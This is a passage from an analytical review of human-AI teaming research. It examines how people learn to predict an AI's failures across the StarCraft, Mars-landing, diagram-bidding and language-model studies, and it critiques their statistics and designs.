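Druce and colleagues chart the improvements, but they don't state how many people took part, and they refer readers elsewhere for the full findings. Without the number of participants, it is hard to tell whether "no significant improvement" means that players learned nothing on their own or that the study was too small to detect what they had learned. Practice may also account for some of the gain, because players received the explanations last, when they had practiced most, and the researchers mention no group that kept playing without explanations.

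The explanations also came with a lot of teaching. Players watched replays of their games, where they could select any action the AI had taken and read what would have changed it. In an example from XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, the AI would have moved to a different place if more than two enemies had been in the top half of the map. A separate model of the AI, which was over 99% accurate on new data, generated these explanations. An experimenter led a tutorial, and players had to read explanations aloud and reflect on their meaning. *Demonstration of an Explainable AI System Performing Human-Machine Teaming* (Moody, Druce and Niehaus, 2022) lists training users' mental models as part of the system. The study is therefore better evidence for guided lessons about the AI than for explanations alone.

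### Avoiding a failure instead of overriding

Once they understood the rule, players often used their own marines to lure the roaches out of the bottom left quarter, so that the AI's group kept fighting properly. Caja doesn't allow this kind of workaround, because a player can't turn a small circle into a large one.

Under the Caja payoffs, a player who knows the rule earns 320 cents by accepting Marvin's 80 right answers and computing the other 20 objects, which earns nothing. If she could change those 20 objects into ones that Marvin gets right, at no cost, she would earn 400 cents. Changing an object would therefore be worthwhile whenever it cost her less than 4 cents.

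Avoiding failures can also take less knowledge than overriding the AI does. The StarCraft AI fails only when both conditions of its rule hold, so a player can prevent the failure by breaking either one. Suppose she has noticed only that the AI fails when there is an enemy in the bottom left. She can prevent every failure by keeping enemies out of that quarter, though she will sometimes lure them away unnecessarily. If she instead takes back control whenever an enemy is there, she loses the AI's help when the number of marines is even and it would have worked.

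She also needs to be able to change one of the conditions. She may lose little by luring a roach, but she can only make an odd number of marines even by losing one, along with 20 points. So one rule can be more useful to know than another of the same length. A radiologist whose software fails on blurred scans can take another scan, but if it fails on elderly patients, she can only override it.

### Why players didn't find the rule themselves

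The StarCraft rule is very simple by the Caja definition because it is one conjunction of two literals. But "an odd number of marines" is a short description only for someone who thinks to count the marines and check whether the number is odd. Each marine lost reverses the condition. Shepard's Type VI concepts have the same property, and people learned those slowest.

A player who doesn't count her marines will think the rule has exceptions. Suppose each of the three roaches is equally likely to be in any quarter of the map. At least one will then be in the bottom left quarter 58% of the time. If the number of marines is odd half the time, she sees the AI fail in half of the situations with a roach in that quarter. The failures look as random to her as the classifier's errors do to a doctor who can't see the blood test, even though the information she needs to predict them is on her screen.

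Caja also gives the player a list of features to consider, while a StarCraft player has to draw up her own from the positions, health and numbers of units that keep moving and dying. With 20 two-valued features, there are 760 possible two-condition rules, compared with 12 in the simplest Caja games. And if she never considers whether numbers are odd or even, she won't test the right rule, however long she plays.

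Her earlier experience may also mislead her. Marvin was new to everyone, while these players were used to commercial games, whose developers try to make the AI behave as players expect. Some said the explanations "made no sense" because no human would fail that way. Druce and colleagues report that some players understood a correct explanation and still rejected it. Others said the AI was scared of big enemies, or built elaborate stories around simple behaviour such as attacking the nearest enemy. One believed that the AI went after the biggest roach and that he had to "bail him out".

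Beliefs like these can outlast a lot of evidence. Suppose a player considers "it gets overwhelmed" 100 times as likely as a rule about odd numbers. The odd-number rule predicts every outcome correctly, while her favourite theory gives each outcome a 70% chance. Even if she weighs the evidence perfectly, she needs 13 waves before the two seem equally likely. Someone who started with no preference would favour the right rule after the first wave.

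Experience can also affect how readily people use automation. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust in autonomous systems, describes an experiment in which people did a distracting task while choosing whether to use an automated aid of varying reliability. Pilots, who were used to automation, tended to use the aid more than students did, but the two groups reacted similarly when its reliability changed.

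Several StarCraft players called the AI terrible and were reluctant to use it. Druce and colleagues treat this as a mistaken belief, but avoiding the AI could be sensible for a player who can't foresee its failures, even if the player is wrong about why it fails. If the AI fails in one wave out of three, handing it a group every time raises the player's expected score only if the gain from a good wave is more than half the loss from a bad one. A failure that killed all five of the AI's marines could lose the player 100 points, in which case the AI would have to gain more than 50 points in each good wave.

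Players also had less chance to watch the AI than Caja players did. The player was busy with her own group while the AI's group fought, and she could easily miss the moment the AI's marines stopped shooting. Her score came only at the end of the wave and covered both groups. A score of 200, from six surviving marines and 80 points of depot health, would be the same whether the AI or the player had lost the other four marines. In Caja, the loss comes immediately, and only Marvin can have caused it.

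Few studies have examined late feedback of this kind. Parakh and Feigh (2026) note that earlier research on bias mostly dealt with single decisions that have immediate outcomes. Their paper, *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human–AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studies how people assign responsibility for results in a game with several AI agents, where each decision affects what happens later.

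A replay helps with both problems, because the player can give it her full attention and see what happened before the score changed. Having to name what she sees may help further. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, studied a structured review in which people look for an AI's bugs after it has acted. They found some evidence that labelling encouraged people who knew the subject to think beyond individual bugs. In Caja, that would mean going from "small red circles" to "small circles". Khanna and colleagues only hypothesize that it made the reviewers more effective.

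### Planted failures and natural ones

Planting a rule lets researchers know exactly when the AI will fail and compare this with what players believe. An AI without a planted rule may not fail in such a rule-governed way. Before working with StarCraft, Druce and colleagues had trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player marks off areas of a board while dodging enemies. The agent played about as well as a person and seemed to dodge enemies skilfully. But its score collapsed when the researchers removed the enemies or marked part of the board in advance, even though neither change made the game harder.

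They concluded that the agent had memorised good moves for the situations it had met in training and had learned no general way to choose moves. Their explanation software had produced nothing sensible about this agent, and they came to think that no sensible explanation existed. The shortest accurate description of its error region might be little more than a list of situations. The StarCraft study shows that people can use a rule about an AI's failures after someone has taught it to them, but it can't show how often such a rule exists.

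Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better partner than a more capable but complicated one. This agrees with Bansal and colleagues' advice, but Druce and colleagues didn't test it in their StarCraft study. They don't report giving some players a weaker, more predictable AI and others a stronger, less predictable one. They also don't compare players whose AIs had different poisonings, which would have shown whether simpler rules were easier to learn in this game. Their results fit equally well with their other proposal, to keep the capable AI and explain it.

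### A landing computer that fails in certain weather

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) varied whether people could see the conditions for failure, which were always visible in the StarCraft game. Each participant commanded a spacecraft in orbit around Mars and decided whether to land a probe. They studied six charts of the planned descent, including its speed and heating, and made a first decision, then saw the computer's recommendation and made a final one. After six practice rounds, they did this ten times.

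For 90 people, the computer was always right. For another 90, it was right 60% of the time and failed under specific weather conditions, which the researchers didn't reveal. Some participants saw only the charts. Others also saw the positions of satellites, the dust storms and the probe's angle of entry, and some of them had to answer questions about what they saw. Those who saw only the charts couldn't find the rule, because the weather was hidden from them, like the blood test.

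When the computer was wrong, people who had seen the conditions agreed with it less often in their final decisions. Agreement on those trials fell towards 40% as the researchers gave people more of this context, a highly significant effect (p = 0.0006). When the computer was right, agreement tended to rise towards 100%. Across all trials, context had no significant effect on final agreement (p = 0.08), but a rise on one kind of trial offsets a fall on the other, so this measure can easily miss a real change.

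Srivastava and colleagues treat 60% agreement with the computer as ideal for people's first decisions, because the computer is right 60% of the time. But a person can agree that often without knowing anything about the computer's errors. The next table is calculated for decisions with two options. It includes a person who reaches both levels that the participants' final decisions were approaching.

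| What the person does | Agrees when the computer is right | Agrees when it is wrong | Agrees overall | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every error | 100% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Agrees at random, 60% of the time | 60% | 60% | 60% | 52% |
| Reaches both levels that participants approached | 100% | 40% | 76% | 84% |
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Even with context, participants accepted many of the wrong recommendations, though they probably did much better than if they had always agreed.

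It is less clear that they had noticed the conditions in which the computer failed. Srivastava and colleagues infer this from how often people agreed with the computer, and report no question that asked participants to describe the pattern. Context also gave people information about the landing itself, and a dust storm near the site is a good reason to abort, whatever someone believes about the computer. Before they saw the charts, the participants with context also learned whether the computer rated the conditions as risky, and this rating was always right. They could have rejected the computer's bad recommendations because the landing looked dangerous, without learning that it failed in certain weather.

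People's first decisions, made before they saw the recommendation, suggest how much the missing information mattered. Without context, these decisions matched the computer's 60% to 75% of the time. A person who agrees 75% of the time with a computer that is right 60% of the time must share at least three-eighths of its errors. The recommendation then confirmed those mistakes. With context, first decisions matched the computer's 55% to 70% of the time, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.21).

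The 2026 conference paper *Navigating AI Errors* treats detecting errors and understanding a system's behaviour as two abilities that a team needs in addition to an accurate AI. The Mars experiment offers good evidence that context helps people detect errors, but much weaker evidence that it helps them understand the computer. Participants' ratings of the computer's abilities did not differ significantly with context (p = 0.48). This would be expected if they judged each landing on its merits, but with groups of about 15 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

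To separate the two, the researchers could make the computer fail in weather that doesn't affect whether a landing is safe. The weather would then help participants only if they had learned when the computer fails. Participants would also need more trials. A computer that is right 60% of the time makes about four errors in ten landings, which gives them little chance to find a rule and use it. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were novices who worked with the computer only briefly, and that they designed the errors to be detectable by novices.

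The experiment shows a limit to the advice from Caja to display fewer features. In Caja the extra features were irrelevant, but on Mars the extra information included the weather condition under which the computer failed. People did better with this information, although they reported more effort and mental demand. Removing the weather to simplify the display would have made the computer's errors look random.

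### Being told about a fault, and faults that stay the same

A person who knows why an AI errs may be able to check each case for the fault, even if she can't predict when it will occur. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025), participants decided where to place food and a generator in a storm-struck city, using maps and suggestions from two AI agents. Each agent succeeded in half of the tasks, and its errors came in random order. In one version, the agents combined the same information about flooding and no-go areas in different ways, so their maps could conflict. The researchers told some participants about this inconsistency and how it affected the maps.

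Participants with an accurate understanding of the agents made better placements over time, without slowing down, and reported less effort. They also accepted more of the agents' suggestions, while participants without that understanding were more vigilant. Telling people about the fault gave them knowledge they might not have acquired from the experiment's 12 tasks alone. Like the StarCraft lessons, though, this depended on researchers who knew the fault because they had planted it.

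Older research on industrial automation supports the idea that consistency makes an unreliable machine easier to work with. The 2017 survey of trust in autonomous systems describes an experiment by Muir and Moray in which people learned to run a simulated pasteurising plant. The operators could learn to trust an unreliable system if it was consistent. The researchers measured trust with questionnaires and by how much the operators relied on the automation.

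But a constant fault in a plant differs from a consistent error region in Caja, because the operator doesn't need to work out when the fault occurs. If a pump always delivers 10% too little, she can leave it on automatic and ask for slightly more. A Caja player, like the commander of the Mars probe, has to recognise the cases in which the AI fails before she can do anything about them.

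## Errors on easy tasks and on hard tasks: a diagram experiment of 2026

Many AIs have a "jagged frontier", meaning that they fail at some tasks people find easy and succeed at some that people find hard. People often expect an AI to fail at the tasks they would find hard themselves. The StarCraft players expected something similar, so a failure triggered by an odd number of marines made no sense to them. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people rely less on an AI that fails at easy tasks than on one that fails equally often at hard ones.

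The researchers had 577 US adults watch an AI tool try to produce ten diagrams, each with three to seven connected boxes, from written prompts. Half were simple chains, and the others had one complication, such as a fork. Each participant saw the tool fail on one, three or five diagrams, which were either the simplest of the ten or the most complex. The researchers planted these errors and showed the diagrams in order of rising or falling difficulty to make the pattern easier to notice. At the end, participants saw a summary with the percentage of errors.

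Participants then saw sketches of eight more diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each. A correct diagram earned them 50 cents. They wrote the prompts themselves and didn't see the results until the end of the study, so they couldn't learn more about the tool while bidding.

### Why an honest bid is the best bid

For each diagram, the computer drew a random price. If a participant's bid was at least that high, they paid the random price rather than their bid and used the tool. Otherwise, they paid nothing and didn't use it. Economists call this the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method.

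Suppose a participant thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success, so using it is worth 30 cents to her. If she bids 20 cents and the price is 25, she misses a purchase that would have earned her 5 cents on average. If she bids 40 and the price is 35, she pays 5 cents more than the tool is worth to her. A bid of 30 avoids both mistakes. She can't save money by bidding low, because her bid determines whether she buys but doesn't affect the price.

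The penalty for a careless bid is small, though. If every price from 0 to 50 cents is equally likely, someone who values the tool at v cents and bids b cents loses (v − b)²/100 cents on average compared with bidding v. Bidding 5 cents too high or too low therefore costs her an average of a quarter of a cent. She may also bid less than 50 cents times the chance of success because she dislikes risk or the effort of writing a prompt.

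### Bids depended on the number of errors

The table compares the mean bids with what a participant would bid if she cared only about average earnings and expected the tool to keep failing at the rate she had seen.

| Errors in ten diagrams | Bid at the observed success rate | Mean bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

Both drops in the mean bid were statistically significant (p = 0.009 and p = 0.028, one-sided tests). But bids fell by only 6 cents between one error and five, while the tool's value at the observed rates fell by 20 cents. Participants may have given weight to their earlier experience of AI, or doubted their own ability to write a good prompt.

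Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made little difference to participants' bids. Those who saw errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who saw them on hard diagrams bid 25 (p = 0.161). Anthis and colleagues had also expected the gap to grow when there were several errors, but it didn't.

The location of errors may still matter. The published figures imply a 95% interval for the difference from slightly below zero to somewhere between 3 and 4.5 cents. Two additional errors lowered bids by 2 or 3 cents, so moving the errors to easy tasks could have an equally large effect that the experiment failed to detect. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents, which turned out to be nearly the whole effect of going from one error to five.

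They also tested whether easy-task errors reduce bids at least as much as two additional hard-task errors would, allowing a margin of 5 cents, and found support in one of two comparisons. This is weak evidence because the margin is larger than the effect of two errors, so the test could succeed even if people ignored whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks.

### People who rarely follow AI

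In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues divided participants by how often they read or watched anything about AI. Among those who rarely or never did, people who had seen five errors on easy diagrams bid much less than people who had seen five on hard ones. The difference was roughly 8 to 13 cents, judging from the published statistics. People who followed AI more often showed no such difference.

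The researchers suggest that errors on easy tasks still affect people with weak expectations of AI. People who follow AI may already have heard that it fails at simple things, and so expect such errors.

The researchers corrected for making many comparisons, but the result looks more precise than it should. The standard error was about 2 cents when they compared two whole conditions, with about 96 people in each, but about 1.3 cents when they compared two subgroups within a single condition, although fewer people should give a less precise estimate. This may be because the analysis treated each person's eight bids as if they came from eight different people, which would exaggerate the significance. A new experiment is needed to confirm the difference.

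### Alignment and clarity

Anthis and colleagues explain their results with two ideas. *Alignment* is how well the AI's pattern of successes and failures matches what the user expected. *Clarity* is how certain the user is about what the AI can and can't do. People readily rely on calculators, whose abilities are very different from a person's, because they know what calculators do. A user needs fewer examples to become certain when an AI's errors fall where she expects, but even when they don't, she can become certain through experience or because the pattern is easy to notice.

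*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar idea in an economic model of generative AI. A system that is very good on average can still be hard to use productively if its users can't tell where it is reliable.

In Caja, players had no reason to expect Marvin to fail on one kind of object rather than another, so alignment hardly mattered. Parsimony and stochasticity affected how quickly players could reach clarity. The definition of clarity doesn't require the user's beliefs to be correct, but a team needs them to be. For example, the StarCraft player who thought the AI went after the biggest roach may have been quite certain of that mistaken belief.

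In the diagram experiment, "fails on the simplest diagrams" and "fails on the most complex diagrams" are equally short rules, and neither had exceptions during the demonstration. If simplicity and consistency matter most, people should cope equally well with both kinds of error. The small difference in bids fits this view but doesn't test it, because no participant saw errors that followed a complicated rule or no rule.

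Some participants may not have learned the rule. Those who saw one error could not tell whether it was part of a pattern. Those who saw three or five errors saw them in an unbroken run at the beginning or the end, so they could have concluded that the tool was improving or getting worse.

The mean bid can't show whether participants learned the rule, either. Suppose the tool fails on half of the eight new diagrams. A participant who knows only its overall success rate bids 25 cents on each. One who knows the rule bids close to 50 cents on the four diagrams the tool can do and nothing on the other four, so her mean bid is also about 25 cents. But if all prices are equally likely, she earns about a dollar over the eight diagrams, while the other participant earns 50 cents.

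Anthis and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could check whether people who saw errors on easy diagrams later bid less for easy diagrams than for hard ones. This comparison would come much closer to measuring people's mental models.

### Studies in which easy-task errors changed beliefs

Anthis and colleagues expected a larger effect partly because of *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023). In that study, people read 30 sentences from shoppers' descriptions of a laptop or a jacket, each labelled as describing one product or the other. They judged whether each label was right, then estimated how many of the labels were right. Ten sentences were easy to classify, ten were difficult, and ten were so vague that people could only guess. For three groups of 45 people, eight labels were wrong, so the true accuracy was 73% in each group.

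| Sentences with the eight wrong labels | Agreement with the labels on those ten sentences | Agreement with all 30 labels | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 21% | 64% | 66% |
| Difficult | 58% | 79% | 73% |
| Impossible | 67% | 86% | 78% |

People thought the system was least accurate when it failed on easy sentences. But Papenmeier and colleagues never told them which labels were wrong, and people caught nearly all the errors on easy sentences while missing many of the others. Someone who recognised every error would have agreed with only 20% of the labels on the ten affected sentences. The three groups' estimates of accuracy differed by less than their rates of agreement did, so the difference in how many errors people noticed is enough to explain the result, without assuming that an easy error counted for more once they had seen it. In the diagram experiment, by contrast,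 the summary told everyone how many errors there had been.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, avoided this problem by telling participants whether an answer was right. They argue that people judge an AI as they would judge a person, by placing it on a single scale of ability. On that scale, failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Suppose a weak student fails 20% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones, while a strong student fails 2% and 40%. If a student is equally likely to be weak or strong, one failure on an easy question raises the chance that the student is weak to 91%, while one failure on a hard question raises it only to 67%.

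This reasoning can mislead people about an AI. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the study's school maths questions correctly, and its success was almost unrelated to how hard people found them. Yet participants expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest. Seeing it get an easy question wrong lowered their estimate of its chances on another question more than seeing it get a hard one wrong. The published coefficient implies that the drop was about 5 percentage points larger.

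Older research on automation also measured people's performance. In two experiments, people searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. When the aid made errors on easy trials, people trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, and they performed worse overall. In one of the experiments, though, the aid that erred on easy trials also erred on difficult ones, so its errors were both more surprising and more widely spread.

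These people may have rejected an AI that could have been the better partner. Suppose a person is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. In 100 cases, one AI's only errors are on 20 easy cases that she can recognise, and another's are on 20 hard cases that she can recognise. If she does those 20 herself, she and the first AI get 99 cases right, while she and the second get 92. The diagram experiment couldn't show this advantage because participants couldn't earn the reward by drawing a simple diagram by hand.

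### How beliefs can shift while bids do not

The diagram experiment itself contains some evidence that beliefs changed. Before and after the tasks, participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". Errors on easy diagrams reduced these ratings by 0.09 points more than errors on hard ones did (p = 0.036, again one-sided). But the statements concern AI in general, whereas a bid concerns one tool and one diagram. Someone who saw a baffling mistake could think less of AI in general and still base her bid on the tool's error rate.

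Even a real change in people's beliefs about the tool might affect their bids too little to be seen. When the reward is 50 cents, a fall of 5 percentage points in the expected chance of success, as in the maths study, lowers the expected reward by 2.5 cents. If people adjusted their bids for this as weakly as they did for the number of errors, they would bid less than 1 cent lower. The observed difference of 1 to 2 cents therefore doesn't contradict the maths study.

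Beliefs have a larger effect when people make a single choice about whether to use an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some were closer to what the user had asked. For example, if a user asked which car seat to buy, a closer answer might explain where to install one, and a more distant answer might be about baby food. Of the people who saw the more distant answers, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the closer ones. In the first group, 1.3% (about six people) went on to use the chatbot, compared with 3.3% (about 15) in the second.

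The parents saw no rule for predicting when the chatbot would misread a question, so its strange mistakes were unpredictable as well as unexpected. The easy-task errors in the diagram experiment were also unexpected, but they followed a simple rule. This difference could explain why only the parents clearly changed their behavior, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux shows that wrong expectations can persist despite a lot of feedback. Participants made 60 choices between a person and an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to choose the person for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. When the AI was presented as a humanlike assistant named Morgan, 34% of participants ended up choosing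 it for everything. When it was presented as a "black box", only 15% did, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. In an earlier, larger sample, fewer people overused the AI when it was presented as a black box, but no more of them chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample had misjudged which problems were hard for humans.

### The experiment that would vary clarity

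Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up that would vary both the difficulty of the tasks and how noticeable the error pattern is. The tool might fail whenever a label contains an unusual character, or at random. Some participants could also receive a description of the pattern. The researchers expect an unclear pattern to reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks do. As of October 2026, they don't appear to have published such an experiment.

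*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines the related question of how well people estimate an automated system's reliability, depending on how noticeable its errors are and how much experience they have with it. But someone can notice every error and still see no pattern in them. To test the advice from Caja, the follow-up would need to keep the number of errors constant, make each one obvious, and vary only the rule. It would also need to compare bids on diagrams inside and outside the error region, and let participants draw a diagram themselves when they expect the tool to fail.

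## Where language models fail, and whether people foresee it

The diagram tool failed on a clear set of tasks because researchers had planted its errors there. People who use a language model at work usually see a few of its answers, in no helpful order, and have to guess from them what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measures how people make that guess.

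Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how a model had answered another and could revise the estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of AI: MMLU, which covers academic and practical subjects such as mathematics and law, and BIG-Bench Hard, which was designed to challenge language models.

In a pilot survey with random pairs of questions, most people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and showed respondents more pairs of that kind. They collected 18,972 examples and kept 492 of them to test the predictor. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT could tell them apart 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule that used only whether the first answer was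 right. So people's inferences are fairly regular, and they depend on what the questions are about.

BERT's predictions also suggest that people are more likely to change their beliefs about a model after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). Seeing a model get a basic question about colour right does little to raise people's confidence that it can do complex chemistry, but seeing it get the question wrong lowers their confidence. Dreyfuss and Raux think people's beliefs don't change for most pairs of questions because people see some abilities as linked, such as maths and physics, and others as separate, such as maths and literature.

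### Better models and costly mistakes

A model can serve its user worse than another model even if it is at least as good on every question. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The first model's user notices its limits and gives it only arithmetic, but the second model's user concludes that it can do all mathematics.

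With 100 questions of each kind, the first user gets 100 right answers and no wrong ones, and the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. Under Caja's payoffs, the first earns 400 cents and the second loses 800. The second user would earn more than the first only if a wrong answer cost less than a right one earned.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in real models by scoring how well people's estimated beliefs matched what each of eight models could do. If b is the believed chance that a model will answer a question correctly, the score gives b points when the model is right and α(1 − b) points when it is wrong, then divides the sum by the highest possible total. The weight α is larger for more cautious users. It is 1 for someone who relies on a model only when she is at least 50% sure it is right, and 99 for someone who needs to be 99% sure. Four of the eight models scored as follows.

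| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best for the least cautious user and worst for the most cautious. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because people become too confident in them.

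The last column supports a weaker conclusion than that. When α is 99, the score is close to the average of 1 − b over the questions the model got wrong. The figures imply that people would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of getting those questions right and Alpaca about 61%. That gap is very small, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions with no margin of error given. The pairs were also sampled at random, and most random pairs don't change people's expectations, so the score mainly reflects what people expected before they saw any answer.

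Dividing by the highest possible total also leaves the number of wrong answers out of the comparison. Suppose GPT-4 gets 20 questions in 100 wrong and Alpaca 60. If people relied on each model in proportion to their beliefs, they would accept about 12 wrong answers from GPT-4 and 37 from Alpaca. The calculus example shows that a better model can be a worse partner, but these scores don't show that GPT-4 was a worse partner than Alpaca.

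All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so their ranking is out of date. The survey did not name any model, so its data on how people generalise are less likely to become outdated, though people's expectations of AI have probably changed too.

### One AI, several tasks

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked whether people expect an AI to be better at some subjects than at others. Their 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of a partner, who was either another person or an AI of similar accuracy.

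Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions in 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Those who saw the real scores adjusted within about six sets, but at the end they still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less from one type of problem to another, an expectation that gives people little reason to look for an error region.

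In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 participants the same simulated assistant for three tasks. The assistant was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in random order. In each trial, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and the AI's. They then estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

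People carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who believed the AI was 10 points more accurate at the end of one task believed it was 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. That seems too strict, because outside the laboratory an assistant that plans trips badly is more likely to be weak in general. Carry-over was unhelpful in this experiment because the researchers had set a different accuracy for each task.

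Some of the carry-over may also come from people who rate every AI highly. The random task order helps with this problem because it determined whether a participant had just used an accurate or an inaccurate AI. The researchers report that the AI's actual accuracy in one task predicted people's starting beliefs about the next when the analysis left out their earlier beliefs. This is the better evidence that experience with one task changes expectations of another.

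Within a task, people moved their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The researchers worked out the proper step from Bayes' rule:

step = (f − m) / (n₀ + t)

Here f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the belief that Bayes' rule gives before the trial, and t is the number of the trial. The firmness of the first belief, n₀, works like a number of earlier observations. Someone who starts at 70% with a firmness of 10 and then sees the AI get three of ten grammar questions right should end at 50%. If she updates at half speed, she ends at 60%.

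The researchers inferred n₀ from what people said they would believe if the AI's next answer were right or wrong. People answer such questions imprecisely, and random error in a predictor makes its effect look smaller, so the true rate may be somewhat above half. Only 3,430 updates from the 7,200 trials passed the strictest quality checks, but looser checks kept more of the data and gave almost the same result.

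Biswas and colleagues describe beliefs about the AI as the main influence on whether people let it answer, but the effect was moderate. They estimate that if someone with a belief of 30% had a 50% chance of delegating, raising that belief to 90% would raise the chance to about 73%. When the analysis included self-confidence, a change in belief affected delegation only about a quarter more than an equal change in self-confidence.

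People did delegate less in the grammar task, where the assistant was usually wrong. The assistant's errors were two-sided, like those in the Caja condition where players seemed to learn almost nothing. One likely reason for the difference is that people could see the boundary of the assistant's error region. Each task had its own tutorial and screen, so people didn't have to discover that the assistant's accuracy depended on the type of task.

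### Whether real error regions are simple

For a real system, someone has to find the features first. In 2018, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz built a tool called Pandora for this. It sorts a system's inputs into groups, using descriptions from people and machines, and fits a decision tree that predicts failure. They studied an image-captioning program made of an object detector, a language model and a component that ranks the candidate captions. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), Pandora could also predict failures caused by small errors building up across the three parts.

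Such a tree helps the developer more than the user, who sees the picture and the caption but not what the object detector reported. It can also find only the patterns that its groups allow. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) calls Pandora effective but notes that it depends on the clustering to produce meaningful groups, and proposes also collecting written failure reports from people. *Detecting algorithmic bias in medical-AI models using trees* (2023) says developers use trees because they are readable, and concedes that more sophisticated methods exist. So a readable tree doesn't show that most of a system's errors fit it.

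Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, measured how well groups of related questions capture language models' errors. They grouped test questions by labels people had already given them, such as the school subject or the skill required. For each group they calculated its coverage, the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group, and its error ratio, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. They counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least a third of the group's questions wrong.

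| Model | Questions | Groups worth teaching | Share of all errors in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | MMLU mathematics | All 5 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | MMLU health | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | School maths, by skill | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | School maths, by skill | 1 | 11.2% |

Some errors therefore fall in regions that can be described, but in three of the four rows most do not. A GPT-4o user who had learned the one rule perfectly would still miss almost nine errors in ten. The 100% in the first row is less useful than it looks, because the rule amounts to "don't use it for mathematics", and a user who followed it would lose all the right answers too.

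The drop from five groups to one suggests that as models improve, their remaining errors become harder to describe. But part of the drop comes from the method, since a more accurate model will have fewer groups above any fixed threshold. The right threshold also depends on the payoffs. Caja's break-even error rate of 20% corresponds to an error ratio of 0.25, which is half the researchers' threshold. A lower threshold would probably bring in more groups. Labels taken from a school curriculum may also miss other patterns, such as long numbers or unusual wording.

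Stringham and colleagues left one skill out of the analysis because accuracy on it was zero and they didn't want an extreme value to distort the results. If the zero was genuine, it was the most consistent error region in the data and the easiest to teach. It could also have come from a fault in the questions or the marking.

### Teaching people the patterns

Stringham and colleagues report that the onboarding method proposed in 2023, which teaches people rules in ordinary language, improved people's accuracy with an image-recognition model but not with GPT-3.5 on MMLU questions. They wanted to know whether the rules were poor or accuracy was a poor way to measure them. A person who knows that the model will probably fail may still be unable to answer the question herself, in which case her accuracy won't improve.

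The rules were part of the problem. The researchers tested several automatic methods of describing failure patterns, using patterns they already knew. Another language model rated how well each description matched the known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The 2023 method never averaged above 3.25. Simply giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored higher in most cases, sometimes around 4.

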